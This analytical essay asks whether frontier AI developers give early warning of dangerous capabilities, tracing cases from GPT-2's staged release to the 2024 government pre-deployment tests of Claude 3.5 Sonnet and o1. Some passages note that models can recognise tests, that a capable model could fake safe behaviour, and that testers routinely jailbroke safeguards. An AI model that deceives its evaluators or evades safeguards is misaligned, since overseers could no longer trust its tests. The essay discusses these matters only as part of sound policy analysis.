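# Does building frontier AI give early warning of dangerous capabilities?

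## What the early-warning claim says and how to test it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Only a few companies train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of them argue that this work serves the public interest because whoever builds the most capable models sees their dangers before anyone else and can warn the world while there is time to prepare. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that developers most often plan for AI that helps people make biological weapons, AI that helps them attack computer systems, and AI that automates AI research.

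Anthropic stated the claim in its plainest recent form in March 2026, when it launched a research unit, the Anthropic Institute, under co-founder Jack Clark. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) dates the launch to 11 March. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that the Institute has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" and would report "candidly" on what the company learns. The Institute took over three existing teams, one that tests the limits of what models can do, one that studies how people use them, and one that tracks effects on jobs and the economy. On the Institute's web page, Anthropic invites applicants to help "surface what only a frontier lab can see".

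Two months later, in a research agenda for the Institute, Anthropic (2026) said that it wanted to develop early warning systems for new threats. It leaned on an argument it had first made in 2023, that good safety research needs close contact with frontier models, and extended it to research on security and the economy. (The agenda also contains a promise to try to be "an early warning signal", but that one is about jobs and economic disruption.)

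The early-warning claim holds only if a developer sees the hazard before others do, interprets it correctly, and tells someone who can act, early enough for the action to help. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. For example, a developer could be the first to measure a capability but tell nobody, or could promptly tell everyone about a capability it has misjudged. In its announcement, Anthropic says that it sees things first and promises to tell others, but it sets no deadline for telling them and offers no way for anyone else to check its interpretation.

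### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides model development into stages that overlap in practice. A developer collects and cleans training data, then runs pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In post-training, the developer refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good outputs, alternating between training and testing until the results are satisfactory. The developer then connects the model to tools such as a web browser or memory, and deploys the finished system.

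During training, a developer can learn things that are hidden from outsiders, meaning everyone without the developer's internal access (governments, academics, independent evaluators, other firms and the public). Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared specify when or how often the company will test for dangerous capabilities, typically during training, before deployment and after it. Nine of the twelve also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still under development.

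A test against a threshold is only as good as its elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to find out the most a model can do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often work internally with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. This gives developers an advantage over researchers who have only the public product and may measure the effect of its refusals and filters instead of the model's underlying ability.

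Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer to count any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. Staff give a model long, real tasks that no test designer thought of, so internal deployment can reveal abilities that the tests missed. One case of internal deployment is Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that Anthropic's staff used widely in the later stages of its development.

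Companies may never release some models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies might govern internal use, describes two incentives for keeping a model private. A company could prefer to have its best model do the work of scarce AI researchers, and it might not want rivals to get the model through the market. If a company never released a model, what it knew about that model would not become public through a release.

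When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders can then begin their own tests.

### Four kinds of knowledge

A developer has four kinds of knowledge along this path: that a model exists, what it can do, how the company made it, and how people are using or misusing it. It helps to distinguish them because secrecy can matter a great deal for one and hardly at all for another.

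Defenders learn little from knowing only that a model exists, but they can't ask to test a model they have never heard of. Kwon and Casper found that regulators have no reliable way to find out on their own which internal systems a company has. One bill before the US Congress would let officials demand code, data and the model itself, but they would already have to know which company to ask. Developers have a commercial reason to keep quiet, because competitors who hear about a training run learn what is coming well before release.

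Any warning is mainly about what a model can do. Outsiders also close more of the gap with the developer on this than on anything else once the model is released, because thousands of people start trying things with it.

OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the change to competition and fear of misuse. A bank that wants to protect its network doesn't need to know how a model was trained, and publishing those details could even leave the bank less time to prepare by helping others copy the model. But outsiders who want to forecast the next capability do need some information about how companies develop their models. Charnock and colleagues argue that knowing the share of computing power a company gives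 to its internal models would help third parties predict what those models can do.

After a model's release, its developer can still know more than outsiders about how it is used and misused. A company that runs a model on its own servers can inspect what customers ask of it, whereas the victim of an attack may not know which model, if any, the attacker used. But the company learns of misuse this way only if someone reviews the logs. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, largely loses this advantage because people can run the model where nobody monitors it.

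### Lead and warning time

The main reason to expect developers to encounter dangerous capabilities first is cost. Pilz and colleagues write the performance *p* that a company gets from an investment *i* as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ converts money into computing operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so each year the same money buys a better model and the same performance costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A dangerous capability therefore tends to appear first at the largest spender, then at smaller firms, and eventually on hardware that individuals can afford. On this account, what society can do about the capability depends on how long it takes to spread from the largest spenders to malicious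 or irresponsible people.

A developer's lead is the time between when it learns of a capability and when outsiders could confirm that capability themselves. Warning time is the time between when someone is told of a capability and when it becomes available to people who would misuse it.

In an invented example, a developer measures a capability on day 0 and tells a regulator on day 40. Outside researchers could establish the capability with their own tests on day 60, and an open-weight model with the same capability appears on day 120. The lead is 60 days, and the regulator's warning time is 80 days.

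Most of those 80 days, though, did not depend on the developer's early access. If the researchers had run their tests on day 60 and told the regulator the same day, the regulator would still have had 60 days. The developer's head start added the other 20. If the developer had told the regulator on day 0, it would have added 60 days, its entire lead and the most it could have added. A long warning time is therefore only weak evidence for the early-warning claim when outsiders could have supplied most of it.

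In an extended version of the example, a rival trains its own model with the same capability, measures it on day 25, and sells access from day 50 with safeguards that users easily get around.

| | No rival | With the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Developer measures the capability | day 0 | day 0 |
| Developer tells the regulator | day 40 | day 40 |
| Outsiders could establish it | day 60 | day 25 (the rival) |
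| Misusers can get it | day 120 | day 50 |
| Lead | 60 days | 25 days |
| Regulator's warning time | 80 days | 10 days |

The rival counts as an outsider because it has no access to the first developer's models. The lead therefore ends when the rival makes its own measurement, even if the public still knows nothing. If the rival had started selling on day 30, the first developer's message to the regulator on day 40 would have come ten days too late. That message would have added nothing if the rival had told the regulator itself on day 25.

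Releasing a model can also let others build a similar one sooner through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, and that the method works even on models whose parameters are secret.

The policy researcher Helen Toner describes a closely related idea, the "adaptation buffer", in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. This is the limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. She estimates that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A 2025 Lawfare article applied similar reasoning to a single case, treating Anthropic's finding about its own new model as a "leading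 indicator" of what widespread models would later be able to do.

Toner's buffer applies to society as a whole, whereas warning time is specific to each recipient. In the case without a rival, a hospital that hears on day 100 has 20 days of warning, however much the regulator had. Her buffer can also start before the capability exists, if someone forecasts it well enough. This matters for the early-warning claim because people can make a good forecast from public trends without a frontier model.

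### Evidence for and against each condition

The best evidence that a developer saw a hazard first would be a dated internal result that came before any outside result and that outsiders could not have got from models already on the market. A company's later recollection that it knew all along is much weaker evidence. Outsiders publishing first would count against the claim, as would the developer learning of the capability from a customer or an accident after release. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that, without rigorous testing, some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only once a model is widely available. They also mention specialised models that need little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computing power of OpenAI's GPT-3, so a model relevant to biological weapons might first appear well away from the frontier developers.

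It is harder to check whether a developer has judged the hazard correctly. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in real use. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Tests can also overstate a danger, and a false alarm makes the next warning less credible. The most convincing support would come from an independent team that tests the same model and gets the same result. Clark conceded in September 2026 that this was missing, telling NPR, "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying" (*Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, 2026).

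Many warnings are also hard to prove wrong. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That may well have been prudent. But "we cannot rule it out" could be true of a dangerous model or a harmless one, so it is little evidence of whether the company judged the hazard correctly.

Whether the developer told someone able to act depends on who was told and what they were given. In a briefing, a developer describes a model's capabilities to officials who cannot test the model themselves. Pre-deployment access lets an outside body test the model before release. The main government testers are the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which had "AI Safety Institute" in their names until 2025.

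Charnock and colleagues give examples that show why the difference matters. For a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR internal documents and answered its questions, which is close to a briefing. David Rein of METR also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI let UK AISI and CAISI attack non-public versions of their misuse filters, and the government testers found ways around them. These tests were of safeguards, not dangerous capabilities, but the same reasoning applies to both. Someone who is only briefed can find the developer's account implausible, but needs access to discover that it is mistaken.

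So far, AI laws tend to require briefings. According to Kwon and Casper's January 2026 reading, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require confidential summaries of risk from internal use but not the underlying test data, and have no mechanism for independent checks. Nuclear regulation is much stricter, and government inspectors on site can see monitoring data as it comes in.

A developer's silence towards the public need not count against it, because details could help attackers and figures on computing power could push competitors to speed up. Charnock and colleagues think a developer can deal with most such worries by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted third parties. If they are right, a developer has much less excuse for saying nothing to a regulator that has the power to act, or for sending a message too vague to act on.

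The last thing to test is timing, which requires knowing when the warning period began and ended and roughly how long the defence takes. In its agenda for the Institute, Anthropic observed that AI capabilities can advance in months while regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators work on timescales of years. Eighty days may be enough to fix one flaw in one program, but it is far too short to rebuild a power company's network or set up the kind of disease monitoring that Toner has in mind. The warning would most clearly succeed if a defender heard from the developer, took a specific measure and finished it before the capability spread. It would fail if misuse came before the message or before any defence could be ready. If nothing bad happens, the warning may have worked or the danger may never have existed, so the best available evidence is what the recipient did with the time.

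## 2019 to 2023: models held back, and the case for building them

### GPT-2 and the staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The company had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, the model could continue for a page or more in coherent English, although getting a good sample usually took a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that people might use such models to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but not the training code or the dataset.

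This warning was unusually open. OpenAI told everyone at once that the model existed, what it could do and which misuses worried the company. It also acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work. It hoped only that fewer groups would do so at first, and that the field would have more time to discuss the consequences.

Over the next nine months OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain the reasoning in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Larger versions tended to write more coherently, so releasing the smaller ones first let OpenAI study each size before deciding whether to release the next, and gave the public time to become a little more skeptical of what it read. OpenAI also let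 four outside institutions study the versions it was still withholding.

These partners mostly used the time to measure the problem. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The score rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The last increase was small, which OpenAI took as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could then write propaganda for them. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, below the accuracy of 99.9% or more that OpenAI had estimated in August a working system would probably need.

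Meanwhile, other people were building the model themselves. In May researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model in the style of GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his copy on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He changed his mind after talking to researchers, according to Solaiman and colleagues.

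Two master's students at Brown University did publish their copy of GPT-2, after OpenAI's August release and before its final one. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no previous experience with language models and used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. They reasoned that OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and that if two beginners could copy it, many others could too. They also thought that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. Because OpenAI had withheld its dataset, the students made and published a substitute, which was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month four years later, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

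The public therefore had at least six months between OpenAI's announcement and the free release of a comparable model. OpenAI's lead over other laboratories ended sooner, when the first of them replicated GPT-2.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had monitored online forums and found some talk of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code or working schemes. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to press coverage of the February announcement and say it had declined by mid-May, so the warning may have created some of the interest OpenAI worried about. They concluded that the threat from less skilled people was not as immediate as they had thought. But they could see little of what states or sophisticated criminals were doing, and they noted that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and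 similar models. The lack of visible misuse therefore doesn't show whether the warning worked or was needed.

Many people had doubted the warning from the start. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discusses accusations that the company was trying to generate hype. The writer was shocked by how good the model was. In late 2016 he had searched the output of dialogue systems he worked on for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context, and now GPT-2 could write a story about English-speaking unicorns. The digital rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Withholding the model might slow down misuse, but it also stopped sceptics from checking OpenAI's claims.

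### GPT-4 and the first Claude

OpenAI handled GPT-4 much more quietly. The model finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and the company released it about seven months later, in March 2023. OpenAI says it spent six months making the model safer and consulted more than 50 experts. In the company's own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

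That was a sensible use of a head start, but it protected people from GPT-4 and did little to prepare them for other models of similar strength. OpenAI published its account of what GPT-4 could do when it released the model, so most people outside the group it had consulted had almost no warning. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), the AI safety researcher Buck names GPT-4 and o1, a later reasoning model that OpenAI kept secret for about ten months, among the big cases in which insiders knew more than he did. He would have liked to know earlier that GPT-4 was more intelligent than one might have expected.

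Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic held its model back to avoid speeding up the field. For the same reason, it generally did not publish work on making models more capable and was cautious even about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Such restraint works against early warning, because a demonstration convincing enough to alert officials will also alert competitors.

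OpenAI had GPT-4 by August 2022, so Anthropic probably no longer led on most of Claude's abilities by then. Both models became available to the public in 2023.

### What insiders missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, after training GPT-4 but before releasing it. Buck writes that the public response seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on ChatGPT and people like him who had already talked to such chatbots. OpenAI already had a stronger model than the one behind ChatGPT, but this evidently did not help it foresee the reaction. Tests of a model's abilities can't show how the public will respond to a free chatbot, and a developer has no special access to that information before release.

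Users also found abilities that OpenAI had not listed. In February 2019 OpenAI expected models like GPT-2 to lead to writing assistants, better dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition. By July, Deep TabNine was using GPT-2 to complete code, after further training on about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub. The example is imperfect, because Deep TabNine's developer had once been an OpenAI intern and code completion is arguably a form of writing assistance. But OpenAI's list did not mention programming, and the ability to write code later became central to fears about AI and hacking.

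Sometimes a different prompt is enough to reveal a capability. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets the model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. OpenAI used this technique, which it credited to an earlier paper, when it measured GPT-4's score of 92% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. People can try new prompts without access to a model's parameters or training code, so the developer's tests before release give only a provisional estimate of what the model can do.

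### Anthropic's case for building large models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, makes the argument that the company later extended to its Institute. The argument's first premise is that large models differ in kind from small ones, with differences that include "sudden, unpredictable changes". If so, researchers who study only last year's models will miss some of these differences.

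OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has evidence on both sides. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, by fitting the formula *L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c* to smaller models. Here *C* is the computing power used in training and *c* is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. The prediction was very accurate, even though the smaller models used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems. That worked well for most of them, but the company left out the 15 hardest, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

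Other results were harder to foresee. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, had collected tasks on which models got worse as they got bigger. GPT-4 reversed the trend on at least one of them, Hindsight Neglect. Outsiders had found the original trend using the models available to them, but only someone with access to GPT-4 could discover that it no longer held on that task. GPT-4 also scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted that jump from the loss curve.

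Some of the unpredictability comes from how researchers measure. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem in multiple-choice tests to the probability a model assigns to the wrong answers. In an invented example, a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong answer 0.25. A larger model raises the right answer to 0.30. It gets the question right if the wrong answer stays at 0.25, but still gets it wrong if that answer rises to 0.35. Forecasters who track only the right answer's probability will be surprised by the score. Better measurement might remove part of that surprise without anyone building a larger model. So the premise looks true of some abilities, but it can't be assumed for all of them.

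The second premise is that some dangers appear only in large models. Anthropic wrote that many of its most serious concerns "might only arise with near-human-level systems", and gave deception and strategic planning as examples of harmful behaviours that smaller models might lack. In 2023 this was a conjecture about future systems, and the company said existing ones posed no imminent concern. It also planned to train such traits into models too weak to be dangerous, to study them safely and anticipate when they would emerge at larger scale. Anthropic therefore expected some advance warning to come from small models, which academics can build too. But studying a trait implanted in a small model can't show whether a large one will develop it on its own.

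Anthropic also said it needed large models because some safety methods work only on them, such as debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers according to written principles. This is a decent reason to do safety research at the frontier, but it has little to do with early warning of dangerous capabilities.

The third premise matters most for early warning. Anthropic wrote that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, it will be essential to have "compelling evidence" of this, and it expected that only work with large models could provide it. But a government institute with enough access to another developer's model could gather at least some of the same evidence without building its own. Anthropic argued in a footnote that ordinary customer access is too shallow, and that a company must develop models itself to do research on their inner workings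 or on further training. That fairly describes what outsiders could get in 2023, but the limits were a matter of policy, which developers could change by giving outside researchers the parameters and enough computing power.

However, at least one of Anthropic's most important warnings did not depend on private evidence. In another footnote to the same essay, the company estimated a chance of more than 10% that it would develop broadly human-level AI within a decade. It said that the facts behind this estimate (computing trends, spending, and the measured link between computing power and performance) were available to anyone, although its staff's familiarity with current models added intuition.

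### The promise to sound the alarm

Anthropic said it did not know how hard AI safety would be, and planned for a range of cases. If existing techniques were nearly sufficient, its work would matter less. If the problem was hard but solvable, it would try to find and spread safe ways of training models. In the pessimistic case, humans could not control a system much more capable than they are. Anthropic would then collect evidence that safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from developing dangerous AI. In a slightly less pessimistic case, it might instead push for a halt while safety research caught up.

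A warning like this would require much more of its recipients than a report that a model is good at hacking. Banks can patch their software, but governments would have to prevent companies, including the one giving the warning, from building a profitable technology. Anthropic did not say what result would trigger the warning, who would receive it, or how soon after the discovery it would come. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, complained in his notes on the essay (*Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*) that it ignored the incentives of founders, funders and staff to accelerate, and left out how the company would relate to governments. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, contrasts the promise with the public optimism of Anthropic's leaders about controlling AI.

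Anthropic also acknowledged that the worst cases might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. A model that behaves well on every test could be safe, or it could be capable enough to fake safe behavior. The company hoped that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained model, would distinguish the two, and called this "a big, risky bet".

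Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, gave lawmakers a shorter version of the argument in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), submitted to the US Senate's forum on AI risk on 6 December. He repeated, nearly word for word, that compelling evidence of danger would require large models, but left out the three cases and the promise to sound the alarm. Although Anthropic had warned earlier that year about AI and biological weapons, Kaplan mentioned them only as an example of the misuse that its safety policy was meant to address. He told senators that this policy would implicitly require Anthropic to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. He also said the company was excited to share what it learned with policymakers.

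Kaplan's statement was brief, and the omission doesn't prove that Anthropic had changed its mind. But a pause at one company is different from telling governments that everyone must stop, and a senator who read only this statement would not have known that Anthropic had promised to do the second. Kaplan explained why the company needed large models but said less about what it would do if they turned out to be uncontrollable.

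### From having a model to giving a warning

Even if all three premises are true, they establish only that someone needs a large model to get certain evidence. The developer could still overlook that evidence, as OpenAI's staff failed to foresee the reception of ChatGPT even though they already had GPT-4. Others might not believe it, and GPT-2 shows how easily people doubt evidence that stays inside the company. The developer might also keep the evidence private without acting in bad faith. In 2019 OpenAI found it awkward even to talk to the groups that had replicated GPT-2, because the conversations touched on proprietary systems and nobody knew whom to contact at each organisation or what process to follow. If well-disposed laboratories struggled to discuss a text generator, it seems optimistic to expect them to discuss something worse without preparation.

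A more basic objection is that if larger models change suddenly and unpredictably, as the first premise holds, a developer can't know before training one that it will be safe to have. The developer would learn that a model is dangerous only after building it, possibly through an accident. On this view, unpredictability is a reason to stop training larger models and study existing ones until researchers can predict what the next one will do.

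Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off" but argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier and dramatically slow research it considered vital. It planned to limit the risk by studying dangerous traits only in models too weak to do serious harm, publicly committing not to develop models past certain capability thresholds unless it could meet safety standards, and letting an independent organisation evaluate its models.

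I expect a sceptic would find this answer incomplete. The point about falling behind is strong if other companies will build the models anyway, but it doesn't make a surprise inside Anthropic less likely. The safeguards also work only if tests catch a dangerous ability soon after it appears. The case for building models to give early warning is strongest for dangers that emerge too irregularly to forecast from small models but gradually enough for a developer to notice before they cause harm. Anthropic did not show that the worst dangers would be of this kind.

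### Release as the warning

OpenAI's approach suggests a different answer, which is to let people see the models for themselves. It said it staged GPT-2's release to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each stage. Four years later it listed "learning from deployment" among the aims of releasing GPT-4. On this view, gradual public releases provide the warning, and people don't have to rely on a company's claims about its models.

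Releasing a model publicly avoids several of the problems with private evidence. Sceptics can run the model, users can find what the developer missed, and officials can try it on problems they understand. ChatGPT is probably the best example, since it reached people who would never have read a technical report. Anthropic published *Core views* a few months after ChatGPT came out, and said it chose that time because the public was becoming more aware of AI progress.

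The cost is that misusers get the model on the same day as everyone else. A release gives no warning time for the abilities of the model released, only for those of its successors, and only if the successors resemble it. With GPT-2 they did. The credibility scores crept up from one size to the next, so someone who had tried the 774-million version had a good idea of what was coming in November. Had the full model been able to do something quite new, the earlier releases would have prepared nobody for it, and OpenAI could not have recalled the parameters once people had downloaded them. (A company that runs a model on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, can at least restrict or withdraw it.)

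OpenAI's view therefore depends on fairly smooth progress, which Anthropic disputes in its first premise. If Anthropic is right about sudden changes, the public can't rely on the last release to prepare it for the next, and someone has to test each new model before it is released. Even in 2019, staged release also relied on outside research, because Cornell and Middlebury were studying the largest GPT-2 while OpenAI still withheld it from the public.

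## 2023 to 2024: developers promise to inform governments

In March 2023, Anthropic promised to sound the alarm but did not say whom it would tell. Over the next eighteen months, governments obtained four sets of promises from developers and imposed one legal duty on them. Each of these specified whom the developers were to inform.

| Channel | Who informs whom | What, and when | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
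| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies inform governments and one another | Dangerous capabilities; no deadline | No |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developers of the largest models inform the US Commerce Department | Training plans, security measures and test results, on a continuing basis | Yes, until January 2025 |
| Bletchley pledge, November 2023 | Leading developers give UK AISI access | New models, before release | No |
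| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies inform the public, and home governments where details are sensitive | Risk assessments, including some before and during training | No |
| US agreements, August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic give the US institute access | Major new models, before and after release | No |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments. They agreed to have both staff and outsiders test their models for dangers, including biological and cyber ones, before release. But they promised only to work towards sharing the findings with governments. The commitments named no office to report to and set no deadline, so a company could wait months to report a dangerous capability and still fairly claim to have kept its word.

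President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was much firmer, and applied to "dual-use foundation models". *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition, which covers models that could substantially help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, could enable powerful cyberattacks, or could evade human control through deception. Nobody can measure these abilities before a model exists, so the order used a provisional threshold based on training computation, which was 10²⁶ operations for most models. A company planning a training run of that size had to tell the Commerce Department and later give it the results of its safety tests.

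O'Brien and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this arrangement. The order rested on a section of the Defense Production Act that governments had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry, so a permanent reporting requirement based on it might not have survived a legal challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that received the reports, was also poorly placed to share them with other agencies on a large scale. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, which left binding disclosure rules to the European Union and individual US states.

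In the Bletchley pledge, made at the British summit of that name, developers offered access to their models instead of reports about them. The British government welcomed companies' commitments to "work with the Institute to allow for pre-deployment testing". Sceptics later pointed out that this wording did not oblige any company to submit any particular model.

At the Seoul summit six months later, sixteen companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including "as appropriate, before and during training", though they decided for themselves what was appropriate. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Haydn Belfield (2025) quotes their commitment on disclosure, under which companies should be publicly transparent unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. Even then, they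 should share the sensitive details with trusted actors such as their home governments.

The August 2024 agreements were with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as CAISI was then called. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, had said earlier that year that the institute would test all new advanced models before release, but the agreements covered only two companies.

### Access before release

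In February 2024 UK AISI said that it had started testing advanced models before their release, according to Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024). In April Politico reported that most of the developers had not kept their side of the Bletchley pledge. According to a summary of the story in a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given UK AISI access to their models before release. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful model available to the public. Both reports can be true if UK AISI's early tests were of Google DeepMind's models.

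Jack Clark of Anthropic answered that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said the company was working with UK AISI on how to do it. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to making companies satisfy a separate body in every country. Both answers have some merit. Outside testers need a working version of an unfinished model, and developers have little time before a launch. However, Google DeepMind had evidently managed to arrange such testing, and the other companies had made their pledge five months earlier without mentioning these difficulties.

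Anthropic gave UK AISI its next important model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before releasing it in June 2024. UK AISI shared the results with its American counterpart, according to ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model puts the firm on a collision*. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that this access was probably as shallow as possible. It reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper, and that Anthropic had described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence, but the concern about shallow access is sound, because users have far more time than testers to get past a model's refusals.

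### The joint tests of Sonnet and o1

The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. They say only that they had access to each model for "a limited period", so outsiders can't calculate how much warning the tests gave the two governments.

The institutes tested both models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tried to break Sonnet's safeguards. The table gives the main scores from *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, summaries published by NIST, the US standards agency that housed US AISI. It shows each model's score beside the best score among the already public models that the institutes used for comparison.

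| Test | Sonnet | Best public model | o1 | Best public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" hacking challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: improving AI models (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

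Both figures for o1 on the apprentice challenges come from the institutes. The score is 36% in NIST's summary but 46% in the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), which would match the best public model. Depending on which figure is right, o1 was either clearly worse than an existing model at this kind of hacking or just as good.

Several of the other differences are too small to mean much. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) calculate the standard error by dividing the spread of scores across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. If each of the 40 hacking challenges is scored as solved or unsolved, Sonnet's standard error is √(0.325 × 0.675 / 40), or about 7 percentage points. Sonnet scored 2.5 points below the best public model, a difference of one challenge. The o1 result is harder to dismiss, because o1 solved every challenge that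 any of the other models solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved.

On multiple-choice questions about biology research tasks, Sonnet did about as well as the public models and mostly much worse than human experts. When US AISI gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Software also improved o1's results. UK AISI also tested both models in biology but did not publish its findings. The institutes routinely got past Sonnet's safeguards. US AISI mostly used jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) that were already public.

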